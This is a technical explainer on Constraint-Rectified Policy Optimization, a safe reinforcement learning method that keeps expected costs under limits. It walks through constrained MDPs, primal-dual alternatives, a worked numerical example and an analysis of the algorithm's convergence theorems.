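# CRPO (Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization): a method for safe reinforcement learning

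## What problem was CRPO designed to solve?

Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO) is an algorithm for safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while keeping certain costs under set limits. At each step, the algorithm raises the reward unless a cost is too high, in which case it lowers that cost. Tengyu Xu, Yingbin Liang and Guanghui Lan published it in *CRPO* (2021), in the proceedings of the 38th International Conference on Machine Learning. The first preprints, from November 2020, were titled "A Primal Approach to Constrained Policy Optimization", and older citations may use that title. Other researchers have since used the abbreviation CRPO for unrelated methods.

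### Rewards, costs and limits

A hospital might use a robot to deliver medicine. At each moment the robot is in some state (its position, its battery level, the people nearby) and takes an action, such as turning or speeding up. It then enters a new state and receives a reward, perhaps one point for each completed delivery. The robot chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In most modern systems a neural network computes these probabilities, and learning means adjusting the network's numerical parameters.

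The usual score for a policy π is its expected total reward,

J₀(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at time step t and E is the average over chance, both in the environment and in the policy's own choices. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a delivery 100 steps ahead is worth about 0.37 of an immediate one. Many algorithms also estimate a value function Q(s, a), the expected total if the robot starts in state s, takes action a and follows its policy from then on. Comparing Q across the actions open in a state shows which of them the policy should choose more often.

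The robot can also do harm. Suppose that it incurs a cost of 1 each time it passes too close to a patient. Costs add up over time just as rewards do, so each kind of cost has its own value function and its own expected total, J₁(π), J₂(π) and so on. A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), the standard model since Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject, combines these totals in one problem:

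maximise J₀(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every cost i.

Here dᵢ is the limit on cost i, and a policy's violation is the amount by which Jᵢ(π) exceeds it.

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost could replace the limits, but the penalty is hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred costs for leaving a safe zone. The robot incurred massive costs with a penalty weight of 1, and with a weight of 5 it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. A limit is also easier to state in advance, since a hospital can say how many close passes it will tolerate but has no natural way to decide how many deliveries a close pass is worth.

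In this model, "safe" means only that the average cost stays within a limit, so a safe policy can still have some very bad episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. Discounting loosens the limit further for hazards that come late. At γ = 0.99, a collision 500 steps into an episode adds less than 0.01 to the total. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that computing the average exactly would take infinitely many episodes, so algorithms have to estimate it from a finite number.

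Researchers also differ on when the limit must hold. Some require only the final policy to meet it, while others require every policy the robot tries while learning to meet it. The stricter requirement matters a great deal if the robot learns among real patients and much less if it learns in a simulator.

### Why the problem is hard

Linear programming finds the best policy when the environment is fully known and has a modest number of states. A learning robot does not know the probabilities that govern its environment, which usually has far too many states to list. It has to improve its policy by making small changes to the parameters, which is difficult because the optimization problem is nonconvex in those parameters.

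In a convex problem, any point halfway between two acceptable points is also acceptable, and small improvements lead to the best solution. Constrained MDPs are not convex in the policy's parameters. Suppose the robot reaches a slippery ramp only by turning left at two junctions in a row. One policy always turns left at the first junction and right at the second. Another always turns right at the first junction and would turn left at the second, which it never reaches. Both avoid the ramp. A policy that averages their probabilities turns left half the time at each junction. Because probabilities multiply along a path, the robot then reaches the ramp in a quarter of its trips, so the average of two safe policies is unsafe. In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a small constrained MDP to prove that the expected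 reward can be non-concave in the parameters and the set of acceptable parameters non-convex. A method that improves the policy in small steps could therefore stop at one that is better than similar policies but much worse than the best one.

### The primal-dual method and its case

Most researchers before CRPO dealt with the limits by way of the Lagrangian, a single function that combines the reward with every constraint:

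L(π, λ) = J₀(π) − Σᵢ λᵢ(Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

Each λᵢ is a multiplier, or dual variable: an adjustable weight that sets how strongly cost i counts against the reward. A primal-dual method alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy's parameters so as to increase L, treating the multipliers as fixed. The second changes each multiplier according to the current violation,

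λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + κ(Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ)),

where κ is a step size. If the robot's close passes exceed the limit, their weight grows and later policy updates avoid them more strongly. If the cost is below the limit, the weight shrinks towards zero and the robot can pursue deliveries more freely. The method thus searches for the penalty that a designer would otherwise have to guess.

For any fixed multipliers, the maximum value of L is at least as large as the best reward that a constraint-satisfying policy can earn. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that make this upper bound as small as possible, and the duality gap is the difference between the smallest bound and the true optimum. In nonconvex problems the gap is often positive, in which case no choice of multipliers makes the bound equal the optimum. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning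 Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for constrained MDPs, despite their nonconvexity. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and Slater's condition, which holds when at least one policy satisfies every constraint with some margin.

The proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Expected reward and expected costs are linear in these frequencies, and the set of achievable frequencies is convex. In the two-junction example, averaging the frequencies of the two safe policies gives a policy that turns left at the first junction half the time and never at the second, because only the policy that turns right at the second junction ever reaches it. The averaged policy therefore stays off the ramp. Although the problem is nonconvex in the policy parameters, its convexity in these frequencies is enough to close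 the gap.

Paternain and colleagues also showed that little is lost when a sufficiently flexible neural network represents the policy. The problem remains difficult in practice, because each setting of the multipliers requires solving an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, which is itself nonconvex. The duality gap can be positive, however, when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere within a range and the policy must allow for the worst case. The gap vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value.

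By 2020, a paper by Ding and colleagues had also established convergence rates for a primal-dual method of this type. Anyone proposing a method without multipliers was therefore competing with an approach that had a sound theory.

### What went wrong in practice

The complaints concerned the multiplier's behaviour during training. Achiam and colleagues found that results depended on its starting value. Starting at zero is natural when the first policies are harmless, but it leaves the robot almost unrestrained until violations build up. Starting at 1,000 kept the simplest simulated robots within their limits but could substantially reduce their reward. Even a high starting value does not ensure that a robot stays within its limit, because the multiplier can fall while the robot is still clumsy and then be too low when it becomes capable. In one run, the four-legged robot roughly kept to its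 limit until about the 350th iteration, when it learned to run. Its costs then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

The step size causes similar trouble. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, needed what they called a time-consuming grid search over starting values and step sizes to get acceptable results from a primal-dual baseline. On one task, the baseline reached a policy as good as their own method's, though with high variance during training. On another, a poor choice of starting value and step size made it the worst of the methods they compared.

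Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the slow response to the form of the update. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down, and the policy then becomes more cautious than it needs to be. The multiplier starts to fall, the cost climbs again, and both can oscillate throughout training. Badly tuned controllers that react only to accumulated error behave the same way. The paper borrows a remedy from control engineering, adding one term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing. This damped the oscillations and gave the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated safety tasks. These failures are therefore much stronger evidence against the plain multiplier update than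 against multipliers in general.

### Earlier alternatives

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, recalculates the multipliers from scratch at every update. It approximates the reward and the costs near the current policy, then looks for the policy with the highest approximate reward that meets the approximate limits and stays within a small distance δ of the current one. If no such policy exists, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only lowers the cost. CRPO later made this fallback one of its two regular kinds of update.

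In tests on simulated robots, CPO kept costs close to the limit, and almost exactly at it in the two simplest environments. Its formal guarantee is much looser. After one update, the cost may exceed the limit by up to √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest effect, over all states, that the new policy's choice of action has on expected cost. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,400 times ε. CPO also needs second-order derivatives and a line search at each update, and Liu and colleagues considered it hard to apply with several constraints. Stooke and colleagues noted that simple Lagrangian methods had matched or outperformed CPO in an earlier comparison on Safety Gym. CPO's inventors contrasted it with primal-dual methods, but Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) classify it as one in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

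A primal method updates only the policy and uses no multipliers. For example, the interior-point method of Liu and colleagues adds to the reward a logarithmic barrier, log(dᵢ − Jᵢ(π))/t, which drops towards minus infinity as the cost approaches its limit. A larger t makes the barrier closer to a hard limit but, as *CSPO* (2026) observes, also makes the gradients near the limit steeper. Since the logarithm of a negative number is undefined, the method needs a policy that already satisfies the constraints, and a randomly initialised policy may not. Liu and colleagues bounded the loss in their training objective by m/t for m constraints. However, their proof assumes that any point where the gradient is zero is an optimum, which is true for convex problems but can fail for this one.

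Another line of work borrowed Lyapunov functions from control theory, where engineers use them to prove that a system stays stable. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Yinlam Chow and co-workers started from a policy known to be safe and used it to calculate a cost allowance for every state. Any new policy that stays within all these allowances also stays within the overall limit. The method always returns a policy that satisfies the constraints, and under certain technical assumptions it returns the best one. However, it needs one constraint per state, which becomes unmanageable when states are numerous or continuous. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), Chow, Nachum and colleagues extended the idea to robots with continuous movements and tested it on a real robot navigating indoors. One of their two versions uses a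 safety layer, introduced in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), which corrects an unsafe action before the robot carries it out. The original layer handled constraints on single steps, and Chow and colleagues adapted it to costs that accumulate over time. Stooke and colleagues judged the Lyapunov methods' gains over Lagrangian ones to be mixed and the methods laborious to implement.

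The primal methods of the time required a safe starting policy or considerable extra complexity, and none had been proven to find the best policy in large problems with neural-network policies. Xu, Liang and Lan wanted to know whether a much simpler primal method, with no multipliers to tune and no need for a safe starting policy, could compete with primal-dual methods in practice. They also wanted to know whether such a method could be proven to reach the global optimum, the best policy among all those that satisfy the constraints.

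## How does the algorithm work?

CRPO can start from any policy, safe or unsafe, and repeats the same loop for a fixed number of iterations. In *CRPO*, each iteration runs as follows:

1. Estimate the value functions of the current policy: Q₀ for the reward and Qᵢ for each cost i.
2. Use these to estimate each expected total cost Jᵢ.
3. If every estimate is at most dᵢ + η, store the current policy in a set, N₀, and take a reward step: a small change to the policy that raises J₀.
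4. Otherwise, pick any cost whose estimate is above dᵢ + η and take a cost step: a small change that lowers that cost.

After the last iteration, the algorithm returns one policy chosen uniformly at random from N₀. The tolerance η is the margin above the limit that CRPO accepts before it switches to reducing a cost.

For the first step, the paper uses temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating Q from experience. Suppose the hospital robot takes action a in state s, incurs cost c, arrives in state s′ and chooses its next action a′. The estimate then changes by

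Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β[c + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where β is a learning rate. The term c + γQ(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the same total that includes one cost the robot has actually observed, and the update moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. Rewards work in the same way.

The second step needs no further interaction with the environment, because Jᵢ is the average of Qᵢ over the possible starting states and the policy's first actions. The algorithm can compute this average in full when there are few states, and when there are many it averages over a random batch of state-action pairs. Either way the result is an estimate, so a policy whose true cost is slightly above dᵢ + η can still enter N₀.

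### The policy update

Reward steps and cost steps use the same update with opposite signs. It is simplest in the tabular setting, where the states and actions are few enough to list and the policy has one parameter w(s, a) for each pair. The softmax formula turns these parameters into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(w(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(w(s, b)).

A reward step changes every parameter by

w(s, a) ← w(s, a) + αQ₀(s, a)/(1 − γ),

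and a step on cost i changes it by

w(s, a) ← w(s, a) − αQᵢ(s, a)/(1 − γ),

where α is the step size. After a cost step, the actions that lead to high costs become less likely and the others in the same state become more likely. Only the differences between actions matter, because adding the same number to every parameter in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged.

This update is the natural policy gradient (NPG). An ordinary gradient step changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the expected total, and that effect almost vanishes once the policy nearly always chooses the same action. NPG corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the (pseudo-)inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. For a tabular softmax policy, this gives the formula above. For a neural network, Xu, Liang and Lan approximate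 the same direction by fitting a linear regression to the estimated Q values.

CRPO can use other policy optimisers in place of NPG. The paper lists several, including trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has a similar purpose but needs less computation. A programmer with working code for one of these can add the cost estimates and the test, then run the same optimiser on whichever quantity the test selects.

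### A worked example

A simple example environment has one state, two actions and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The action "fast" has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while "slow" has a reward and cost of 0. If the policy chooses "fast" with probability p, the expected discounted totals of reward (J₀) and cost (J₁) are both p/(1 − 0.5) = 2p. The limit on J₁ is d = 1, so the best policy that satisfies it has p = 0.5 and earns J₀ = 1. In this example, the algorithm starts at p = 0.8 with a tolerance of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, and it knows all values exactly.

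For both reward and cost, Q is 1 + p for "fast" and p for "slow", a difference of 1. Each step therefore changes the difference between the two parameters by 0.1 × 1/0.5 = 0.2. The parameter difference is the log-odds of "fast", ln(p/(1 − p)). An ordinary gradient step with the same step size would change the log-odds by 0.064 at p = 0.8 and by 0.004 at p = 0.99.

| Iteration | Log-odds | p | J₀ = J₁ | Step taken |
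|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | 0.800 | 1.600 | cost |
| 2 | 1.186 | 0.766 | 1.532 | cost |
| 3 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 1.457 | cost |
| 4 | 0.786 | 0.687 | 1.374 | cost |
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.643 | 1.285 | cost |
| 6 | 0.386 | 0.595 | 1.191 | cost |
| 7 | 0.186 | 0.546 | 1.093 | reward |
| 8 | 0.386 | 0.595 | 1.191 | cost |
| 9 | 0.186 | 0.546 | 1.093 | reward |

Six cost steps bring J₁ below 1.1. The policy then alternates between p ≈ 0.546 and p ≈ 0.595 until the algorithm stops, an oscillation that some later methods try to remove. Only the policy with p ≈ 0.546 passes the test, so it is the only one in N₀ and CRPO is certain to return it. Its cost exceeds the limit by 0.093, which is within the tolerance. Its reward is 1.093, which is higher than that of the best policy that satisfies the constraint, but only because it exceeds the limit.

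The tolerance works like a higher limit. With η = 0.5, the algorithm would return a policy with a cost of 1.457. A designer who cannot accept any excess can lower d to compensate. With d = 0.9 and η = 0.1, CRPO takes one more cost step and returns a policy with p ≈ 0.497 and a cost of 0.993, just under the original limit of 1. The run also has to be long enough, because if it stopped after six iterations, N₀ would be empty and the algorithm would have no policy to return.

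### The same example with a multiplier

Xu, Liang and Lan argue that CRPO responds faster than primal-dual methods because it switches as soon as a cost crosses the threshold, while their multipliers take time to grow and then shrink. We can use the example to check this against a primal-dual method of the kind Ding and colleagues studied, which also uses NPG for the policy.

Each policy update now uses the value function of the Lagrangian, Q₀ − λQ₁. Since "fast" has an advantage of 1 in both reward and cost, each update changes its log-odds by 0.2(1 − λ). "Fast" therefore becomes more likely when λ is below 1 and less likely when λ is above 1. After each policy update, the multiplier λ changes by κ(J₁ − 1), where κ is the dual step size. The table shows two runs that start with λ = 0 and the same policy as before.

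| | κ = 0.1 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ first exceeds 1 | step 13 | step 2 |
| Highest cost | 1.88 | 1.68 |
| Cost first falls below 1.1 | step 31 | step 7 |
| λ falls back below 1 | step 50 | step 13 |
| Lowest cost after that | 0.12 | 0.32 |

With κ = 0.1, the primal-dual method's multiplier is too small to restrain the policy for the first 13 steps, and the violation grows from 0.6 to 0.88. The method needs 31 steps to bring the cost below 1.1, while CRPO starts reducing the cost immediately and needs six. With κ = 1, the primal-dual method needs only seven. Its slow start is therefore largely due to the choice of κ, but a designer has to find the right value, and CRPO has no such parameter.

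The larger step does not remove the second delay. By the time the cost is acceptable, the multiplier has risen to about 2.2 in the first run and 3.5 in the second. The policy keeps moving towards "slow" until the multiplier falls below 1, and it loses most of its reward in the meantime. In this example the reward then starts to recover, although *CRPO* describes the delay as the time the multiplier takes to reach zero.

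These swings are consistent with the theory of primal-dual methods. Ding and colleagues proved a guarantee about the average reward and average violation over all iterations, so periods of excessive caution can offset periods of constraint violation. CRPO instead requires each policy in N₀ to pass the constraint test individually.

### Where the switching rule came from

The switching rule is more than 50 years older than CRPO. It descends from a subgradient method that *Solving Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints Efficiently* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) credits to Polyak's *A general method for solving extremal problems* (1967). A subgradient extends the gradient to functions with kinks, such as |x| at zero. At each point, Polyak's method checks the value of the constraint function. It takes a step to improve the objective if that value is acceptable, and a step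 to reduce the constraint function otherwise. *About some works of Boris Polyak on convergence of gradient methods* (2023), a review in Russian, notes that researchers still work on such methods for very large problems because each iteration needs little memory.

Dvurechensky, Gasnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Advances in Low-Memory Subgradient Optimization*, call steps on the objective "productive" and steps on a constraint "non-productive". Their survey covers convex problems, for which a method of this type needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of the best value and of the limit. They also show that the total length of the non-productive steps taken on a constraint, divided by the total length of the productive steps, is an approximately optimal multiplier for that constraint.

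The one-state example behaves in the same way. Once CRPO begins to alternate, it takes one cost step for every reward step, a ratio of 1, which equals the optimal multiplier. CRPO has no multiplier to store or tune, but the ratio of cost steps to reward steps weights the cost against the reward much as a multiplier would.

Polyak's method requires exact values of the objective, the constraint and their subgradients. Guanghui Lan, who later co-wrote *CRPO*, and Zhou adapted it to problems where only random samples are available, in *Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints* (2016). Their method, cooperative stochastic approximation (CSA), estimates the constraint from samples, compares the estimate with a tolerance and takes a step based on a sampled subgradient. It returns a weighted average of the points that passed the test, whereas Polyak's method returns the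 best of them. Averaging is reasonable because the problem is convex. CSA handles one constraint and, like the methods in the survey, needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². If the objective and the constraint are both strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, a number proportional to 1/ε is enough.

Basu and Nandy (2019), in *Optimal Convergence for Stochastic Optimization with Multiple Expectation Constraints*, extended CSA to several constraints. When more than one constraint's estimate is too high, their method picks one of those constraints at random and takes a step to reduce its value. Both worked at LinkedIn and wanted to choose settings such as the gap between advertisements in a news feed. They also argued that Lan and Zhou's proof did not properly handle the way each decision to switch depends on random samples and earlier random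 decisions. Their new proof confirmed the same rate of convergence, again for convex problems.

Much of CRPO's loop therefore already existed. *CRPO* presents the handling of several constraints as an advance over CSA, but Basu and Nandy's method, which it does not cite, already did this in the convex case. CRPO extends the loop to reinforcement learning. It uses learned value functions for the estimates and replaces the subgradient step with a policy optimiser such as NPG. It also replaces the average with a random draw from N₀, since averaging the parameters of safe policies can produce an unsafe one. The proof was harder to extend because the convex analyses rely on an inequality that can fail for constrained MDPs, so Xu, Liang and Lan needed a different argument to show that the method reaches the global optimum.

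The older line of work on switching methods has also continued outside reinforcement learning. *humancompatible.train* (2025) describes a software toolkit that includes a switching method for weakly convex objectives and constraints, which can be somewhat nonconvex. Users can set separate step sizes for the objective and the constraint, whereas CRPO's basic update uses the same step size α for both.

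### How the cost step differs from CPO's recovery step

Achiam and colleagues wrote CPO's cost-only fallback, the recovery step, as

θ ← θ − √(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b,

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, b is the gradient of the cost and H is the Fisher information matrix. The direction H⁻¹b is the natural gradient of the cost, the same direction that CRPO follows in an NPG cost step. The square root sets the length of the step so that the policy moves by the full permitted distance δ, according to CPO's approximation of that distance. A line search then shortens the step if necessary. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), which extends CPO to several agents, describes this formula as a TRPO step on the cost. If CRPO uses TRPO as its optimiser, the two methods therefore lower a cost in essentially the same way.

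CPO takes a step purely to reduce cost only when no update within its allowed step size would meet its approximate limits. CRPO takes such a step whenever an estimated cost exceeds its limit dᵢ by more than the tolerance η, even if a nearby policy satisfies the limit. CPO's ordinary update also accounts for the limits while raising the reward, but CRPO's reward step ignores them.

In the one-state example with δ = 0.01, both methods lower the cost at p ≈ 0.595, where the limit is too far away for CPO to reach in one update. At p ≈ 0.546, CRPO takes a reward step and returns to p ≈ 0.595, while CPO can now reach the limit and moves to p ≈ 0.4997, with a cost of 0.9995. CPO has to solve a small constrained optimization problem at each update, whereas CRPO only has to compare each estimated cost with a threshold.

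## What do the convergence theorems guarantee, and why do they hold?

*CRPO* contains two convergence theorems for the version of the algorithm that uses NPG updates. Theorem 1 covers the tabular setting, and Theorem 2 a simple neural network. Both bound the reward gap, J₀(π*) − J₀(π), between the returned policy π and π*, the best policy that satisfies every constraint. They also bound how much π violates each limit.

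### The tabular theorem

Suppose that CRPO runs for T iterations in an environment with |S| states and |A| actions. The step size is α = (1−γ)^1.5/√(|S||A|T), and the starting policy can be anything. By Theorem 1, with probability at least 1−δ, the reward gap and the violation of each limit are both at most of order

√(|S||A|) / ((1−γ)^1.5 √T),

and the tolerance η has to be of the same order. The gap and the violation are averages over the random draw from N₀, while δ covers the chance that the value estimates go wrong. The number of constraints does not appear in the bound.

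The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so reaching an error of ε takes about ε⁻² policy updates. Each update requires new value estimates, which take roughly T steps of temporal-difference learning, so the whole run requires about ε⁻⁴ observed transitions. Both α and η depend on T, so a designer has to choose T before the run starts.

The constants are large. For a delivery robot with 100 positions, four possible moves, γ = 0.9, a uniformly random starting policy, and rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, the constants from the proof give a tolerance that can be as high as 10,600/√T. No expected total can exceed 10 in this example, and the tolerance falls below that maximum only after about 1.1 million iterations. It reaches 0.1 after about 11 billion. The theorem shows that CRPO converges to the global optimum, but it is little help in deciding how long to train.

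### The proof

Xu, Liang and Lan track how far the current policy is from π*. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(π) = E*[ln(π*(a|s)/π(a|s))],

where E* is an average over the states that π* visits, with later visits discounted, and over the actions it takes there. D is zero if π matches π* in those states, and large if π rarely chooses the actions that π* prefers.

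A reward step multiplies the probability of each action by exp(αQ₀(s, a)/(1−γ)), then divides by a number Z(s) so that the probabilities add up to 1. It therefore lowers D by

E*[αQ₀(s, a)/(1−γ) − ln Z(s)].

For small α, ln Z(s) is close to αV₀(s)/(1−γ), where V₀(s) is the expected total reward from state s under the current policy. An identity called the performance difference lemma then connects the change in D to the reward gap:

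J₀(π*) − J₀(π) = E*[Q₀(s, a) − V₀(s)]/(1−γ).

Together these give one inequality for a reward step and, by the same reasoning, another for a step on cost i:

- reward step: fall in D ≥ α(J₀(π*) − J₀(π)) − error
- cost step: fall in D ≥ α(Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π*)) − error

Part of the error is of order α² and comes from approximating ln Z(s). The rest comes from mistakes in the estimated Q values.

The performance difference lemma replaces the convexity inequality used in earlier proofs for switching methods. It holds for any two policies, even when the problem is nonconvex in the policy's parameters. It also uses the same average E* for the reward and every cost, so the proof can add up progress from reward steps and cost steps even though the algorithm switches objectives.

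CRPO takes a cost step only if the estimate of Jᵢ(π) is above dᵢ + η. Since π* satisfies the limits, Jᵢ(π*) is at most dᵢ, so Jᵢ(π) exceeds Jᵢ(π*) by at least η, apart from estimation error. Each cost step therefore lowers D by at least αη, minus the error, whichever violated constraint the algorithm picks. The proof needs the tolerance η to be positive because a cost step in response to a negligible violation might bring the policy no closer to π*. Ding and colleagues call this tolerance a "careful relaxation of the constraint" and count it as a drawback.

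D cannot fall below zero, so the falls over the whole run cannot add up to more than its starting value, D(π₀). Summing the inequalities over T iterations gives

α Σ (J₀(π*) − J₀(π)) + αη × (number of cost steps) ≤ B,

where the sum runs over the policies in N₀, and B is D(π₀) plus the accumulated errors. With the theorem's step size, B stays bounded however large T is.

Xu, Liang and Lan make η large enough that αηT/2 ≥ B. If all T steps were cost steps, the left-hand side would be at least 2B, which is impossible, so N₀ cannot be empty. There are then two cases:

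1. If the reward gaps in N₀ add up to more than zero, fewer than half the steps are cost steps. N₀ then holds at least T/2 policies, and their average gap is at most 2B/(αT), which is the bound in the theorem.
2. If the gaps add up to zero or less, the policies in N₀ earn at least as much as π* on average, as in the one-state example.

The bound on violation follows from the test for entering N₀. Every policy that passes has a true cost of at most dᵢ + η plus the error in its estimate. To bound the average error, Xu, Liang and Lan divide the total error by the size of N₀, which they take to be at least T/2. In the second case N₀ may be smaller than that, but the bound still holds because an earlier step of their proof bounds the error at each iteration by √((1−γ)|S||A|/T), whatever the size of N₀. This argument requires accurate estimates of every cost at every iteration, which adds only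 a logarithmic factor to the learning time. It also strengthens the theorem slightly, because with probability at least 1−δ every policy in N₀ meets the bound on violation, not just the average over them.

CRPO also uses the noisy estimates to choose between a reward step and a cost step. Basu and Nandy had raised this difficulty about Lan and Zhou's proof. Xu, Liang and Lan consider the event that every estimate in the run is accurate, which has probability at least 1−δ. When this event occurs, the argument above holds for any sequence of reward and cost steps.

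### No need for duality

The proof uses only two properties of π*, that it satisfies the limits and that it earns a certain reward. It doesn't use multipliers, the duality gap or Slater's condition, so Theorem 1 holds even if no policy satisfies the limits with any margin. Ding and colleagues assume Slater's condition with a margin ξ. Their bound on violation contains the term 2/ξ, which grows to infinity as ξ approaches zero, and their algorithm uses ξ to cap the multiplier. The reasoning behind Theorem 1 can also work when the duality gap is positive, provided that inequalities like the two above still hold. A later robust extension of CRPO uses this.

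### The neural-network theorem

Theorem 2 allows infinitely many states. The policy is a network with one hidden layer of m units, followed by a softmax, and a second network of the same shape estimates the value functions. Training changes only the weights between the input and the hidden layer. In the main text of *CRPO*, the reward gap and the violation are both of order

1/((1−γ)√T) + 1/((1−γ)^2.5 m^(1/8)),

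apart from a logarithmic factor in the second term. That term reflects the limited capacity of the networks, and longer training does not remove it. Halving it takes 256 times as many hidden units.

The first term is missing a factor of m. The theorem's tolerance contains m/((1−γ)√T), and a policy can enter N₀ with a violation as large as the tolerance, so the proof cannot bound the violation more tightly than that. The full version of the theorem in the appendix has m/((1−γ)√T) in both bounds. The factor of m arises because the length of a parameter update can grow with √m, and the second-order error grows with the square of that length.

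For a network of fixed width, the error still falls as 1/√T until it reaches the level set by the second term. But reaching an arbitrary accuracy requires a wider network, which needs a longer run. Ignoring logarithmic factors and factors of γ, reaching an error of ε takes about ε⁻⁸ hidden units and ε⁻¹⁸ policy updates, whereas the formula in the main text suggests ε⁻² updates.

The appendix has two smaller mistakes. The tolerance includes a factor αT that should cancel out. The other mistake is the conclusion that there is no violation if the policies in N₀ earn at least as much as π*. Those policies may earn more because they exceed a limit. The bound on the error at each iteration fixes this second mistake, as it does in the tabular case.

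The theorem rests on four stated assumptions:

- The numerical features that describe states and actions do not bunch together near any plane through the origin.
- The value functions of all policies belong to a class that infinitely wide networks of this type can represent while staying close to their random starting weights.
- Extreme errors are rare in the value-learning updates.
- Extreme errors are also rare in the sampled cost estimates.

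The proof works without the last two, but the bound then depends much more strongly on δ.

Xu, Liang and Lan add a fifth condition in the appendix. Every policy the network can express must visit the states and actions that π* uses, and do so often enough. This is a real restriction, although they introduce it as involving no loss of generality. If the best route runs through the hospital's east wing, a robot that almost never goes there learns little about it, and the bound becomes very large. The tabular theorem makes a related assumption about how often each policy visits each state in the long run, so neither theorem covers how the robot should explore.

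Under these conditions the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, which deep networks used in practice usually do not. The bound is also far too loose for networks of ordinary size. With 128 hidden units and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 54,500 before any constants, while the total discounted reward is at most 100 if each step's reward is at most 1. Xu, Liang and Lan argue that similar results hold for TRPO because it amounts to NPG with an adaptive step size, but their proofs use a step size fixed in advance.

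### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem guarantees safety during training. The starting policy may violate the limits badly, and a step that lowers one cost may raise another. In the first case of the proof, almost half of all iterations can be cost steps, each taken at a policy whose estimated cost is too high.

The returned policy may also exceed its limits slightly, unless the designer lowers them to compensate. Ding and colleagues proved that, for their primal-dual method, tightening the constraint by an amount of order ε removes the average violation and keeps the reward gap of order ε, as long as some policy satisfies the original limits with room to spare (Slater's condition). The same adjustment works for CRPO, but it makes the theorem less general by adding this condition.

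The bound on the reward gap applies only to the average over policies in N₀. Suppose N₀ holds 1,000 policies, of which 50 earn 10 less reward than the optimal policy and the rest match it. The average gap is 0.5, but a policy drawn at random from N₀ has a 1 in 20 chance of falling short by 10. Returning the last policy in N₀ would not avoid this risk, because that policy meets the bound on constraint violation but has no guarantee on reward.

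CRPO already estimates J₀ for each policy, so it could instead return the policy in N₀ with the highest estimate, much as Polyak's method does. That policy's true J₀ would be at least the average over N₀ minus twice the estimation error. Both bounds would then apply to a single policy without a random draw, and the algorithm would need to store only the best policy so far.

### Convergence rates of primal-dual methods

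Xu, Liang and Lan present CRPO's 1/√T bound on violation as an advantage over the 1/T^(1/4) bound that Ding and colleagues proved in 2020 for a primal-dual method with function approximation. In the extended version of that work, published in 2023, Ding and colleagues proved a rate of 1/√T for both the reward gap and the violation, up to an approximation error. They also reduced the number of sampled trajectories from order ε⁻⁶ to order ε⁻⁴. They kept the same algorithmic framework and attributed the slower rate to their earlier method of proof. The comparison in *CRPO* was therefore between two proofs and is not evidence that multipliers slow convergence.

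In the tabular setting with exact values, their bound on the average reward gap is 7/((1−γ)²√T), which does not depend on the number of states or actions. For the robot with 100 positions, this is 700/√T, compared with about 11,900/√T from Theorem 1. Much of the difference comes from a loose step in CRPO's proof. When the values are exact, Hoeffding's lemma limits the second-order error to α²/(8(1−γ)⁴) per step. With a suitable step size, the rest of the proof then gives a bound of about 300/√T. These bounds therefore don't show a clear theoretical advantage in speed for either method.

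Li, Guan and colleagues (2021), a team that included all three of CRPO's inventors, first submitted a faster primal-dual method in January 2021, two months after the first CRPO preprint. Their paper, *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, reaches an error of ε with a complexity of about 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. This matches the best possible rate for convex problems with convex constraints.

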